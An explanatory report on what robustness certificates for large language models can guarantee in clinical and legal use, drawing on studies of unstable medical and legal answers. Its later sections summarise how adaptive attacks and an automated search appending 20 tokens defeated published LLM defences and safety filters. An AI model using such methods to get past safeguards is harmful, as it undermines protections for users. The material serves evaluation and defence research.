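# Certifying the robustness of large language models for high-stakes use: what can be guaranteed and what cannot

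## What does it mean to certify a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A robustness certificate for an LLM is a guarantee, with stated assumptions, that some property of the output holds for every input in a given set, or for at least a given share of the inputs that come up in practice. An example is a proof that replacing any two words in a patient's question cannot change the model's answer from "unsafe" to "safe". The idea comes from software engineering. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes how engineers use formal verification to prove that a program meets a written requirement or to produce a counterexample, and how researchers have adapted those methods to neural networks.

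Auditors also issue certificates, but of a different kind. The international standards body ISO describes certification on its page *Conformity assessment* as written assurance from an independent organisation that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. That assurance can be based on an inspection of how a company works. ISO 9001, the best-known standard of this type, sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system but not for its products, according to IAF and ISO's *IAF ISO Communique Expected Outcomes ISO 9001*. A company could therefore hold an ISO 9001 certificate even if nobody had proved anything about its language model. Legal and regulatory requirements are separate from both kinds of certificate. From here on, "certificate" has the mathematical or statistical sense.

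### Tokens, sampling and labels

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, one pass through the network yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a special end token or the response hits a length limit. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a method for verifying LLMs, write the probability of a whole response as a product over these steps:

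$$\mu_p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_M(t_i \mid p\, t_1 \cdots t_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $s = t_1 \cdots t_n$ is the response, and $P_M$ is the model's next-token distribution. Each prompt therefore has a distribution over answers rather than a single answer, so a harmful response with a small probability can be absent from many trial runs and still appear later.

The operator can also change this distribution with a setting called temperature, which raises or lowers the chance that the model outputs less likely tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives separate confidence intervals for the same prompt and model at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. A guarantee for one temperature does not automatically hold for the other.

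A language model has too many possible responses to check one by one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) takes a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a response of about 100 tokens as typical. That gives $50{,}000^{100}$ possible sequences, or roughly $10^{470}$.

The same network can also be used as a classifier, a function $f$ from texts to a handful of labels. The prompt asks for one label from a fixed list, such as "safe together" or "not safe together", and the software takes the label with the highest probability and discards everything else. An LLM is a generator when it is used to write free text. Certification research developed around classifiers, mostly for images, and much of the difficulty of certifying LLMs comes from the move to generators.

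### Stable and wrong

The answer to the question "Can a patient on simvastatin take clarithromycin?" is no. Simvastatin is a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and clarithromycin is an antibiotic. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, advice for clinicians in the British NHS, lists the pair as contraindicated because the antibiotic raises the level of the statin in the blood, which can damage muscle and in rare cases kill. The table in Drug Safety Update's *Simvastatin* (2012), from the British medicines regulator, also lists the pair as contraindicated.

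The same question could be worded as "My patient takes simvastatin and needs a course of clarithromycin, any problem with that?" A model is stable if its answer keeps the same meaning when the question is reworded like this. A model that replies "no problem" to every wording is perfectly stable and dangerous. Accuracy, meaning that the answer is correct, is a separate property. A certificate of stability alone does not establish accuracy, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025).

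Real models can be consistently wrong. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek three times on each examination. On an English question about the volume of fluid to flush through after a dose of epinephrine, DeepSeek was wrong in all three runs and ChatGPT was right in all three. On the same question in Chinese, DeepSeek was right in all three runs and ChatGPT was wrong in two. Agreement between runs was high on every examination (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.9 or more, where 1 is complete agreement), even on the quiz where DeepSeek scored 71.4% in one run. However, agreement between reruns of an identical question is the easiest kind of stability to achieve.

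Models are less robust to rewording. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases drew conflicting answers. (The second figure can be larger because a model may change from one wrong answer to another.) *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions with answers to five paraphrases of each. Only a minority of the models consistently chose the same option, and those that did often had low accuracy. So neither consistency nor accuracy is a good proxy for the other.

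### Five parts of a certificate

Any certificate, whatever the method behind it, has five parts, and a reader who cannot find one of them should be suspicious.

1. The system it covers. This means the exact model together with its prompt, its sampling settings and any software around it. The details matter more than one might expect. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use randomised smoothing, a technique that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority label. Their certificate covers that majority vote. It does not cover the LLM when somebody queries it directly. Their procedure also strips less informative words out of the input first, and they compute the guarantee on what remains.
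2. The inputs it covers, either as a set (every text with at most two words replaced) or as a distribution (questions of the kind that pharmacists send in).
3. The property that the output must satisfy. Together with the inputs, this makes up the specification. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write it as a precondition and a postcondition: whenever the input satisfies the first, the output must satisfy the second.
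4. The confidence level. Cullen and colleagues divide certification methods into exact ones, which calculate bounds through the network itself and involve no sampling error, and high-probability ones such as randomised smoothing, which estimate from random samples and so have some chance of issuing a false certificate.
5. The assumptions. Typical ones are that the test questions resemble the questions that will arrive later, or that whatever judges the answers judges them correctly.

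Some recent work puts this list into a form that software can check. *GenOS* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write code, defines a certificate as a bundle of a declaration of which outputs count as the same at each stage of a pipeline, numerical bounds on how far behaviour can drift, a joint probability of statistical failure, and, for each safety check, either a justification or an explicit admission that there is none. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proof checker lists every axiom a proof used and rejects the certificate if any of them is missing from a short list of standard axioms and declared assumptions. This catches undeclared assumptions, but a person still has to find out whether the declared ones are true.

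### The local guarantee

The basic guarantee in this field concerns one input $x$ and everything close to it:

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \le d: \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

In words, no change of size $d$ or less alters the label. For images, distance usually measures how much the pixel values change. For text, Wang and colleagues count the positions at which the two token sequences differ (the Hamming distance), so $d = 2$ covers every way of replacing up to two tokens. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the largest $d$ for which the statement holds the "maximal safe radius". Computing it exactly is intractable, so methods compute a lower bound, called the certified radius. The distance of any successful attack gives an upper bound.

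Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness slightly differently. They require $f(x')$ to equal the true label $y$, whereas the formula above requires it to equal $f(x)$, the model's own label. Their version also requires the model to label $x$ correctly, but it can be applied only when someone already knows the right answer. For a new question from a new patient, nobody knows the right answer yet, so only the version with $f(x)$ can be used.

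Even a small $d$ allows a large number of texts. For a 20-token question and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 475 billion texts with at most two replacements. Running the model on all of them is infeasible, so the guarantee has to come from a mathematical argument that covers the whole set at once.

A method for producing such guarantees is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. It may still return "unknown", and many sound methods often do. A sound method can therefore be useless, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a method "complete" only if it never returns "unknown" and its negative verdicts are always right. The soundness requirement is slightly weaker for methods that rely on samples. At 95% confidence, the procedure may issue a false certificate in at most 5% of the random draws.

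Counting tokens is a poor measure of meaning, though. If each word is one token, replacing "simvastatin" with "rosuvastatin" in the drug question changes the text by a distance of only 1, but it flips the right answer, because the Specialist Pharmacy Service allows patients to continue rosuvastatin with clarithromycin. A valid certificate with $d = 1$ around the simvastatin question would therefore prove that the model gets one of the two questions wrong. The harmless rewording about "a course of clarithromycin" differs from the original in length and in nearly every position, so it falls outside any radius that a method could plausibly certify.

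*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* deals with this by dropping the single radius. The user declares two finite lists for each text, one of edits that keep the meaning and one of edits that change it. An embedding, which is a map from texts to points in space, places the original and all its variants. The certificate then establishes that every edit on the first list lands nearer to the original than any edit on the second:

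$$\max_{x' \in G_{\mathrm{inv}}(x)} \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert^2 \;<\; \min_{x' \in G_{\mathrm{sig}}(x)} \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert^2$$

This captures what a pharmacist would want much better than a token count does. The claim is still modest, because it applies to the embedding and not the model's final answer, and it covers only the rewordings on the list.

### Free text needs a checker

The condition $f(x') = f(x)$ is trivial to test when the model outputs labels. With free text, it usually fails simply because two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. If the model samples its tokens, $f(x)$ can also vary between runs on the same input.

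Small changes to a model's output can matter a great deal or not at all, as two examples from Ghitu and Wicker show. In a laboratory instruction, changing 2.3 g of a copper compound to 2.2 g alters very little text but may ruin the procedure. In advice on cleaning a kitchen surface, opening with "To" instead of "You" makes no difference, but recommending bleach with ammonia instead of bleach with water matters a great deal. Their guarantees concern tampering with training data rather than rewording of inputs, but free text poses the same difficulty in both cases. They therefore define two properties. Stability means that no token of the output changes, which is much stricter than requiring the output to keep its meaning. Validity means that the output stays out of a predefined harmful set.

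A sound method for certifying classifiers can become unsound when it is applied carelessly to language models. For example, a method might certify each token of a response separately, as though each were a classifier's label. The certificate for the tenth token then assumes that the first nine are fixed. If an attacker changes the third token, the model computes the tenth from different text, and the certificate no longer applies.

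Certifying that free text keeps its meaning therefore takes a checker, a person or program that decides whether two answers mean the same. The formula becomes

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ in the set}: \quad C\big(f(x), f(x')\big) = \text{same}$$

and a good part of the difficulty has moved into $C$. Wadhwa and colleagues use a simpler checker, which reads one complete response and returns pass or fail. It can be a search for a string, a program that analyses code, a trained classifier or another LLM, provided that it always returns the same verdict on the same text. They are candid that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so that their guarantees hold relative to the checker. In the drug example, the Specialist Pharmacy Service wants clinicians to avoid clarithromycin with atorvastatin "if possible", while with simvastatin the combination is contraindicated. A checker that treats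 those two pieces of advice as equivalent will support a certificate that is mathematically valid and clinically useless.

### Three forms of guarantee

The local guarantee is a worst-case guarantee for one input. It means that no perturbation in the set makes the model fail, including perturbations no one has tried. No guarantee for that input is stronger, but it gives no information about the next input.

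Other certificates bound a failure rate over a distribution of prompts. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in their paper on *Lumos*, a programming language for writing specifications. The certifier draws $N$ prompts independently from the distribution, runs the system on each, counts the $k$ acceptable responses, and computes an interval that contains the true rate of acceptable responses with confidence $1-\delta$, usually the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). With 1,000 prompts and no failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 0.37%. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this is the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed systems, because some failures are inevitable in such a large input space. That seems right for guarantees over all possible prompts, but the argument is weaker against worst-case guarantees over a small set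 around one prompt, which may contain no failures.

A certificate can also control the error rate among the answers that the system releases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) has a model answer multiple-choice questions and state its confidence as a number, which a second step then corrects against past results. If the corrected confidence $\hat{c}$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the answer goes out. Otherwise the question goes to a person. The quantity to bound is

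$$R(\tau) = \Pr\left[\hat{y} \neq y \mid \hat{c} \ge \tau\right]$$

the probability that a released answer $\hat{y}$ differs from the correct one $y$. Unlike the stability guarantees above, this one is about accuracy, so it needs questions with known answers. It also needs a second number beside it, the share of questions that the system answers at all, because a system that passes nearly everything to a person can meet a very strict bound on the remainder.

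Suppose a model answers the simvastatin question wrongly only when the writer uses a brand name, which happens in one query in 2,000. A certificate that the failure rate is below 0.37% is true, even though those patients get bad advice. A bound on the error rate among released answers may well be true too, since the errors are few, but it doesn't protect those patients if the model is confident when it is wrong. A sound worst-case method could not certify the model on this question if the perturbation set included brand names.

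## What would doctors and lawyers need guaranteed, and how far are current systems from it?

A pharmacist's question about a drug, a patient's message to a clinic and a lawyer's question about a contract can all go to the same model, but each user would want a different guarantee. Each guarantee would have to cover both the changes to the input that should leave the substance of the answer the same and the changes that must alter it. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) list the usual harmless changes, such as typing errors, paraphrases and rearranged sentences, and warn that a model pushed too hard towards consistency may adapt poorly to new inputs.

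| Use | The answer should survive a change in | The answer must respond to a change in |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical question | wording, brand or generic drug name, the writer's mood | the drug, the dose, "allergic" or "not allergic", kidney function |
| Triage of patient messages | tone, capital letters, stray spaces, details with no bearing on the illness | a new symptom, its duration, "fever" or "no fever" |
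| Summary of a medical record | layout, order of the notes, repeated passages | the date of an operation, an abnormal test result, a drug started or stopped |
| Legal research | names of the parties, order of the facts, which side is asking | the jurisdiction, the date of the events, a later ruling that overturns a precedent |
| Contract or statute question | names, wording of the question, spelling mistakes | "may" or "must", a deadline, a "not", the version of the statute in force |

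The two columns are hard to fill in because a change that is harmless in one question can alter the right answer to another. A doctor or lawyer therefore has to fill them in for each type of question. A typing error is usually harmless, but a lost decimal point turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg. The order of facts rarely matters, unless it is the only sign of whether a rash came before or after the tablet. A patient's sex is irrelevant to a broken wrist but relevant to abdominal pain. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) wanted to vary only details that could not affect the medical answer, so in *The Medium is the Message* they dropped 39 of 100 cancer cases and 28 of 175 Reddit health posts in which the patient's sex might matter. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares how clinicians and models react to such changes, adds that some changes of format may hide or play down clinical information.

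### A clinical specification and a legal one

In one case used by Gourabathina and colleagues, a 55-year-old man with newly diagnosed stage III lung cancer has felt more tired than usual for a week and asks whether he should be concerned. Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort such messages into level 0 (manage at home), level 1 (see a clinician) and level 2 (emergency care today), and its oncologists assign this message to level 1. They could write the following specification.

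- **Harmless versions, $G(x)$.** The oncologists approve 20 paraphrases. Each comes in three tones, in normal or lower-case letters, with or without stray spaces, and with the patient's sex given as male, as female or not at all. That makes 720 messages.
- **Urgent versions, $S(x)$.** These are the same 720 messages with one more sentence: "I had chemotherapy ten days ago and my temperature is 38.5 °C."
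- **Required output.** Every message in $G(x)$ gets level 1 or higher, and every message in $S(x)$ gets level 2.
- **Limit on over-referral.** Of the messages that the clinic's doctors would place at level 0 or 1, the system sends at most 5% to emergency care.

If $L$ stands for the level that the system assigns, the third line becomes

$$\text{for all } x' \in G(x):\ L(x') \ge 1, \qquad \text{for all } x'' \in S(x):\ L(x'') = 2$$

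The first condition is "at least 1" rather than "exactly 1" because sending a sick patient home is worse than arranging an unnecessary appointment. Without the limit on over-referral, a system could meet both conditions by sending everybody to hospital.

The two lists hold only 1,440 messages, few enough to run them all. If the system always returned the same output for the same text, a complete run without a failure would prove the two conditions for this patient. (The limit on over-referral is a rate, so it would need a statistical certificate.) But a system with an independent 1% chance of failure on each message would get through all of them without a failure only about once in two million attempts. Real failures cluster on particular phrasings, so the true odds would be better, but a model that is right 99% of the time is still unlikely to pass.

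For the legal case, limitation periods are convenient, because the answer comes from a calculation. A limitation period is the deadline for bringing a lawsuit. Suppose a lawyer asks on 7 October 2026 whether a client can still sue over a written contract that the other side broke on 10 May 2021, and that the law allows six years in State A and four in State B. These periods are invented, but the laws of US states do diverge. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, left lawsuits based on state law out of their test set for that reason. With $b$ for the date of the breach, $T_s$ for the period in state $s$ and $t$ for today's date, the right answer is

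$$a = \begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } t \le b + T_s\\ \text{no} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In State A the client has until 10 May 2027. In State B the deadline passed on 10 May 2025.

- **Changes that must not matter.** These are the names and trades of the parties, the side that is asking, the order of the facts, the wording, and spelling mistakes outside dates and names of states.
- **Changes that must matter.** Replacing State A with State B turns yes into no. So does moving the breach back by one year in State A.
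- **Required output.** The answer gives yes or no, the last date for suing, and the statutory provision. The provision must exist, be in force and support the answer.
- **Missing facts.** If the question does not name the state, the system asks for it and gives no answer.
- **Exclusions.** The specification does not cover cases in which something pauses or extends the deadline. A lawyer has to rule that out first.

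Much of the risk lies in the exclusions. A system could satisfy all the other lines and still mislead a client whose deadline a court had paused.

### Medical answers that move when they should not

Gourabathina and colleagues tested something close to the half of the clinical specification that covers harmless changes. They gave patients' messages to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, and extracted three yes-or-no recommendations from each response: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed further clinical resources. They then made nine kinds of changes to the messages, none of which added or removed clinical information. Some advice would have changed anyway because the models sampled their answers at temperature 0.7, so the researchers subtracted the rate of change they saw when they reran the original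 messages.

On average, the alterations changed the advice about managing at home in an extra 7.3% of cases. More dramatic language had the largest effect, at 12.9%, compared with 6.4% for stray spaces and 6.0% for lower-case letters. More worryingly, the alterations raised the rate at which the model wrongly told patients to look after themselves by about 4 percentage points, measured against clinicians' judgements. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Stray spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

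One weakness of the design is that the smaller Llama model wrote four of the nine alterations, including the dramatic one, and also extracted the recommendations from the responses. The researchers checked its work by hand, but it may have occasionally altered a clinical fact. Such errors cannot explain the effect of lower-case letters or stray spaces, because a simple script made those changes.

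All four models are now old and the exact percentages are probably out of date, but the underlying problem remains. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each question, the model received the abstracts of the relevant clinical trials, which should have favoured consistency because it did not have to remember or find the evidence. The researchers asked each question in a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") and a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each answer as describing the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

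The two forms led to the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs. When the researchers repeated the positive question word for word, the conclusions agreed in only 76.2% of pairs, so about 24 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement would have occurred without any change of framing. Some of that disagreement may come from the judging model, which had to fit every answer into one of four categories. Even so, a system with this much variation between runs could not meet either specification.

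Framing mattered more in longer conversations. Over four turns, in which the user cited a friend's experience and then announced a decision, agreement fell from 78.4% between repeated conversations to 70.7% between oppositely framed ones. An earlier study, *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), also found that GPT-4o became less accurate when the prompt included someone else's opinion in assertive language. However, Yun and colleagues found no sign that plain language made the models more susceptible to framing than technical language did. They suggest that the shared documents may have helped, a benefit that would not extend to a system that searches for evidence using the patient's words.

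In the same study, opposite framings lowered the average similarity between two answers, measured with a medical embedding model, by only 0.01 to 0.03 compared with repeats of the same framing. A checker that treats similar texts as equivalent would therefore have had very little information for detecting answers whose conclusions differed.

### Medical answers that stay put when they should move

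A model can also fail by sticking to a familiar answer after the question has changed. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam dataset, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. A model that had worked out the correct treatment should notice that it isn't listed.

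All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three lost 26 to 37 points. Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. That conclusion may be too strong, because "none of the other answers" is an awkward option that requires a model to reject every alternative, and 68 questions is a small sample. The two models designed for step-by-step reasoning lost the least, so newer reasoning models may well do better. But the result shows that a score on the original questions poorly predicts the score after one change.

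*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tests the same weakness with new cases written to suggest a familiar but wrong answer. Models including o1 and versions of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek did poorly compared with physicians. They were also overconfident, which weakens any safeguard that sends a case to a person only when the model's confidence is low.

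Exam questions also differ from clinical work in that they supply facts a doctor would first have to obtain by asking questions and ordering tests, as *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardised cases, revealing the facts in stages. Medical students scored each stage against a reference manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026). The news site Technology Networks reported that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the facts, but that all of them did consistently poorly at earlier steps such as listing the possible diagnoses. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between performance on exam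 questions and on complex reasoning.

Contrary to older claims, LLMs can now diagnose from a complete case description, but a patient's first message is rarely that complete. A certificate for exam-style questions does not cover such messages, however high the accuracy it guarantees.

### Summaries and the people who check them

A summary of a medical record can fail by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, gave five models material from 20 published case records and asked them to put the events in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. In one case, a model's account of the laboratory results omitted a sharply raised lactate level, which can mean that the patient's tissues are short of oxygen. A specification for summaries therefore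 has to list the facts that must appear, as well as forbid false ones.

Seven annotators with medical training found hallucination rates of 24.6% for GPT-4o on the ordering task and 18.7% on laboratory results, while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at or below 0.5% on both. Because models from roughly the same period differ this much, a hospital can learn almost nothing about the model it is buying from a single "hallucination rate for LLMs".

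But the annotators often disagreed with each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.27 on the type of error and 0.35 on how dangerous it was. Kim and colleagues call this moderate, though it seems lower than that. One annotator objected that a timeline by GPT-4o left out the patient's gastric bypass six years earlier, another objected to how it handled two visits to the doctor, and a third to findings placed at the wrong time. All three objections look reasonable, so whoever builds a checker for summaries has to decide whose judgement it should reproduce.

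### Legal answers

Legal questions often contain a mistake that the system should correct. For example, someone may ask why a judge dissented in a case where that judge joined the majority. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that the models of its time frequently gave plausible answers to questions with false premises, and could not always predict when they would make things up. It concluded that the risk is highest for people who represent themselves in court, who are also the least able to spot the error. The paper's error rates are surely out of date, but a legal specification should still include questions with false premises and require the system to reject those premises.

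Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested an even more basic requirement, that a model give the same answer to the same question. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented, and had o1 condense each into five paragraphs, changing the names and giving the best arguments for both sides. They asked each of three models 20 times per case which party should win. They set the temperature to zero and chose every other available setting to reduce randomness.

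| Model | Questions with conflicting answers in 20 runs | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The first column probably understates the problem. If a model favours the other party in 1% of runs, there is still about an 82% chance that 20 runs will all agree and the question will count as stable. Claude was by far the most consistent model, yet it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Checking its answers with a second model would not have helped much, because GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other 79% of the time, far more often than either agreed with the court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the five-paragraph summaries may have tilted some questions towards one side, or that similar training leads the models to similar answers.

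These percentages are for models from 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The questions were also deliberately hard. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed in how much weight they gave the arguments, much as the judges had differed. *Caveat Lector* (2024) holds that identical questions should get identical answers, but concedes that a lawyer's answer is of limited use as a standard because another lawyer may answer differently.

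Where the law is unsettled, a specification would do better to require that the model always set out both positions and state that the question is open, rather than name the correct winner. The answer to the limitation question, however, follows from two dates and a number of years, so if a model gives conflicting answers, at least one of them is wrong.

### Why temperature zero does not settle it

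Even at temperature zero, where the software takes the most probable token at every step, the same question can produce different answers. Rounding is one likely reason. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6.

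An LLM performs many additions for each token, and the hardware spreads them over many processing units that may not combine their results in the same order every time. The effect on the token probabilities is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different text, and a single changed word early in a legal analysis can lead to a different conclusion. This has more chances to happen in a long answer, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had asked the models to think step by step.

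They also mention that a company may send identical requests to servers with different hardware, or split the work between processors whose load varies from moment to moment. They could not tell which of these causes was at work because the models are proprietary. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but none of these causes.

For certification, this means that $f(x)$ may not be a function of the text $x$ alone, since the output can also depend on the hardware and how busy it is. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model may be able to fix the order of the calculations, though this usually makes the model slower. A hospital that sends its questions to a company's servers generally can't. In that case, a run of all 1,440 triage messages without a failure doesn't prove that the next run will have none, because it samples the system's behaviour only once on each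 message.

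## Why is passing tests not a guarantee?

The triage specification for the lung cancer patient covers only 1,440 messages, so a clinic could try them all. Most specifications cover far more inputs than anyone could run, so a test reaches only a tiny part of them. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the model never fails on the set, although a single failure would disprove it, because an input nobody tried may break the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry in security research, where an attacker needs only one method that works but a defender has to show that none can.

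### Two bounds

Take 1,000 patient messages, and let $R$ be the share for which no alteration in the perturbation set makes the model fail. $R$ is the model's worst-case robustness on these messages. Suppose testers look for harmful alterations and find one for 300 of the messages. $R$ is then at most 70%. Suppose also that somebody has proved, for 200 of the messages, that no harmful alteration exists. $R$ is then at least 20%. In general,

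$$\text{share proven safe} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \text{share that withstood every attack}$$

For the remaining 500 messages, no one has found a failure or proved that none exists. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound on robustness, but only better proofs can raise the lower bound. Without any proof, the lower bound stays at zero, no matter how many attacks the model has withstood.

Some papers state the bounds the other way round. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, measure the damage an attacker can do:

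$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}(x)} d\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the perturbation set and $d$ measures how far the output moves. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Reportedly, the gap between the two bounds was already wide for image classifiers and is wider for LLMs.

### Too many texts to try

Even a 20-token question has too many variants to run, and longer texts have far more. In a 300-token message, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 44,850 pairs of positions, and each position in a pair can take 99,999 other tokens:

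$$\binom{300}{2} \times 99{,}999^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{14}$$

At 1,000 runs a second, testing all these variants would take about 14,000 years. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. If 1,000 of the variants made the model fail, a million tests on randomly chosen variants would have roughly a 1 in 450,000 chance of finding even one of them.

Most of the variants are gibberish, and a clinic might reasonably care only about the plausible ones. With five sensible substitutes for each token, replacing two tokens gives about 1.1 million variants, which a computer could test. But replacing five gives about 60 trillion, and an ordinary paraphrase changes more than five.

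### Searches that miss what is there

Testers therefore search for failures instead of listing every input. An automated search typically makes a change, measures whether it brought the model closer to failing, and builds on the changes that helped. This can find failures that random sampling would almost never find. But if the search finds none, either the model is robust or the search is too weak, and the tester can't tell which from the result alone.

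*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes an experiment that separates the two explanations. The researchers used GPT-2, a language model small enough to run millions of times, and found by brute force short texts that made it continue in a very unusual way. For example, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama" after "Barack", but the right few words beforehand can make it produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers then tested two automated search methods on such cases, where a solution was known to exist. One method solved 11.1% of the cases and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to alter, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

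If someone had used the better search as a robustness test, GPT-2 would have appeared to withstand attack in about 89% of cases, when the true figure was zero. Search methods have improved since 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But running a search on cases where failures are known to exist, and counting how many it finds, is still a good check on any robustness test.

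### Defences that passed their own tests

Over the years, many defences for image classifiers have looked strong until somebody tested them harder. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that had appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were reported to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system, but none came with a proof. The team's attacks defeated six completely and one partially.

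The usual attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, which shows which small changes to the pixels would increase the error fastest. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step with no usable gradient. Standard attacks then failed, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the missing gradient or averaging over the randomness. Adversarial training, one of the other two defences, trains a model on attacks against itself. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images, but this is an upper bound because a stronger attack might lower it.

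*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concluded that attacks very often fail only because the tester makes a correctable mistake in applying them. It recommended that researchers adapt their attacks to each defence. Many did, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a program that adapts attacks automatically. On ten of the 24 defences tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more failing inputs than the best existing test suite.

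The same thing has now happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

Some studies of this kind may pick weak targets, but Athalye and colleagues took a whole group of defences from one conference. A better reason for caution is that these results concern deliberate attacks. They don't imply that a model which handles ordinary patients' messages well in tests will fail on 90% of them in use. They do show that developers are poor judges of their own defence's worst case, even when they try to be thorough.

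*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training and randomised smoothing as some of the defences that have held up. But adversarial training scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kind of attack used in training. Randomised smoothing comes with proofs of robustness, typically for changes to the input that are too small to see.

### Twenty added tokens

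In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured an upper bound on the robustness of several LLM defences. An automated search with full access to the model and the defence chose 20 tokens to append to each of 50 harmful requests. A request counted towards robustness if the search failed to get a harmful response or, where the defence was a detector, failed to get the request past it.

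Four of the defences involve no randomness: a filter that rejects improbable text, two kinds of additional safety prompt, and a form of adversarial training. The other three randomly alter the input before the model reads it.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four defences without randomness | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 82% | 86% | 82% |
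| Random masking of tokens | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Random changes to characters | 62% | 68% | 64% |

The 2% represents a single request that one defence protected on one model. Most of these non-random defences had scored much better in earlier tests because the software optimised text split into tokens one way, while the model received the same text split another way. Correcting this mismatch lowered the measured robustness by more than 30%.

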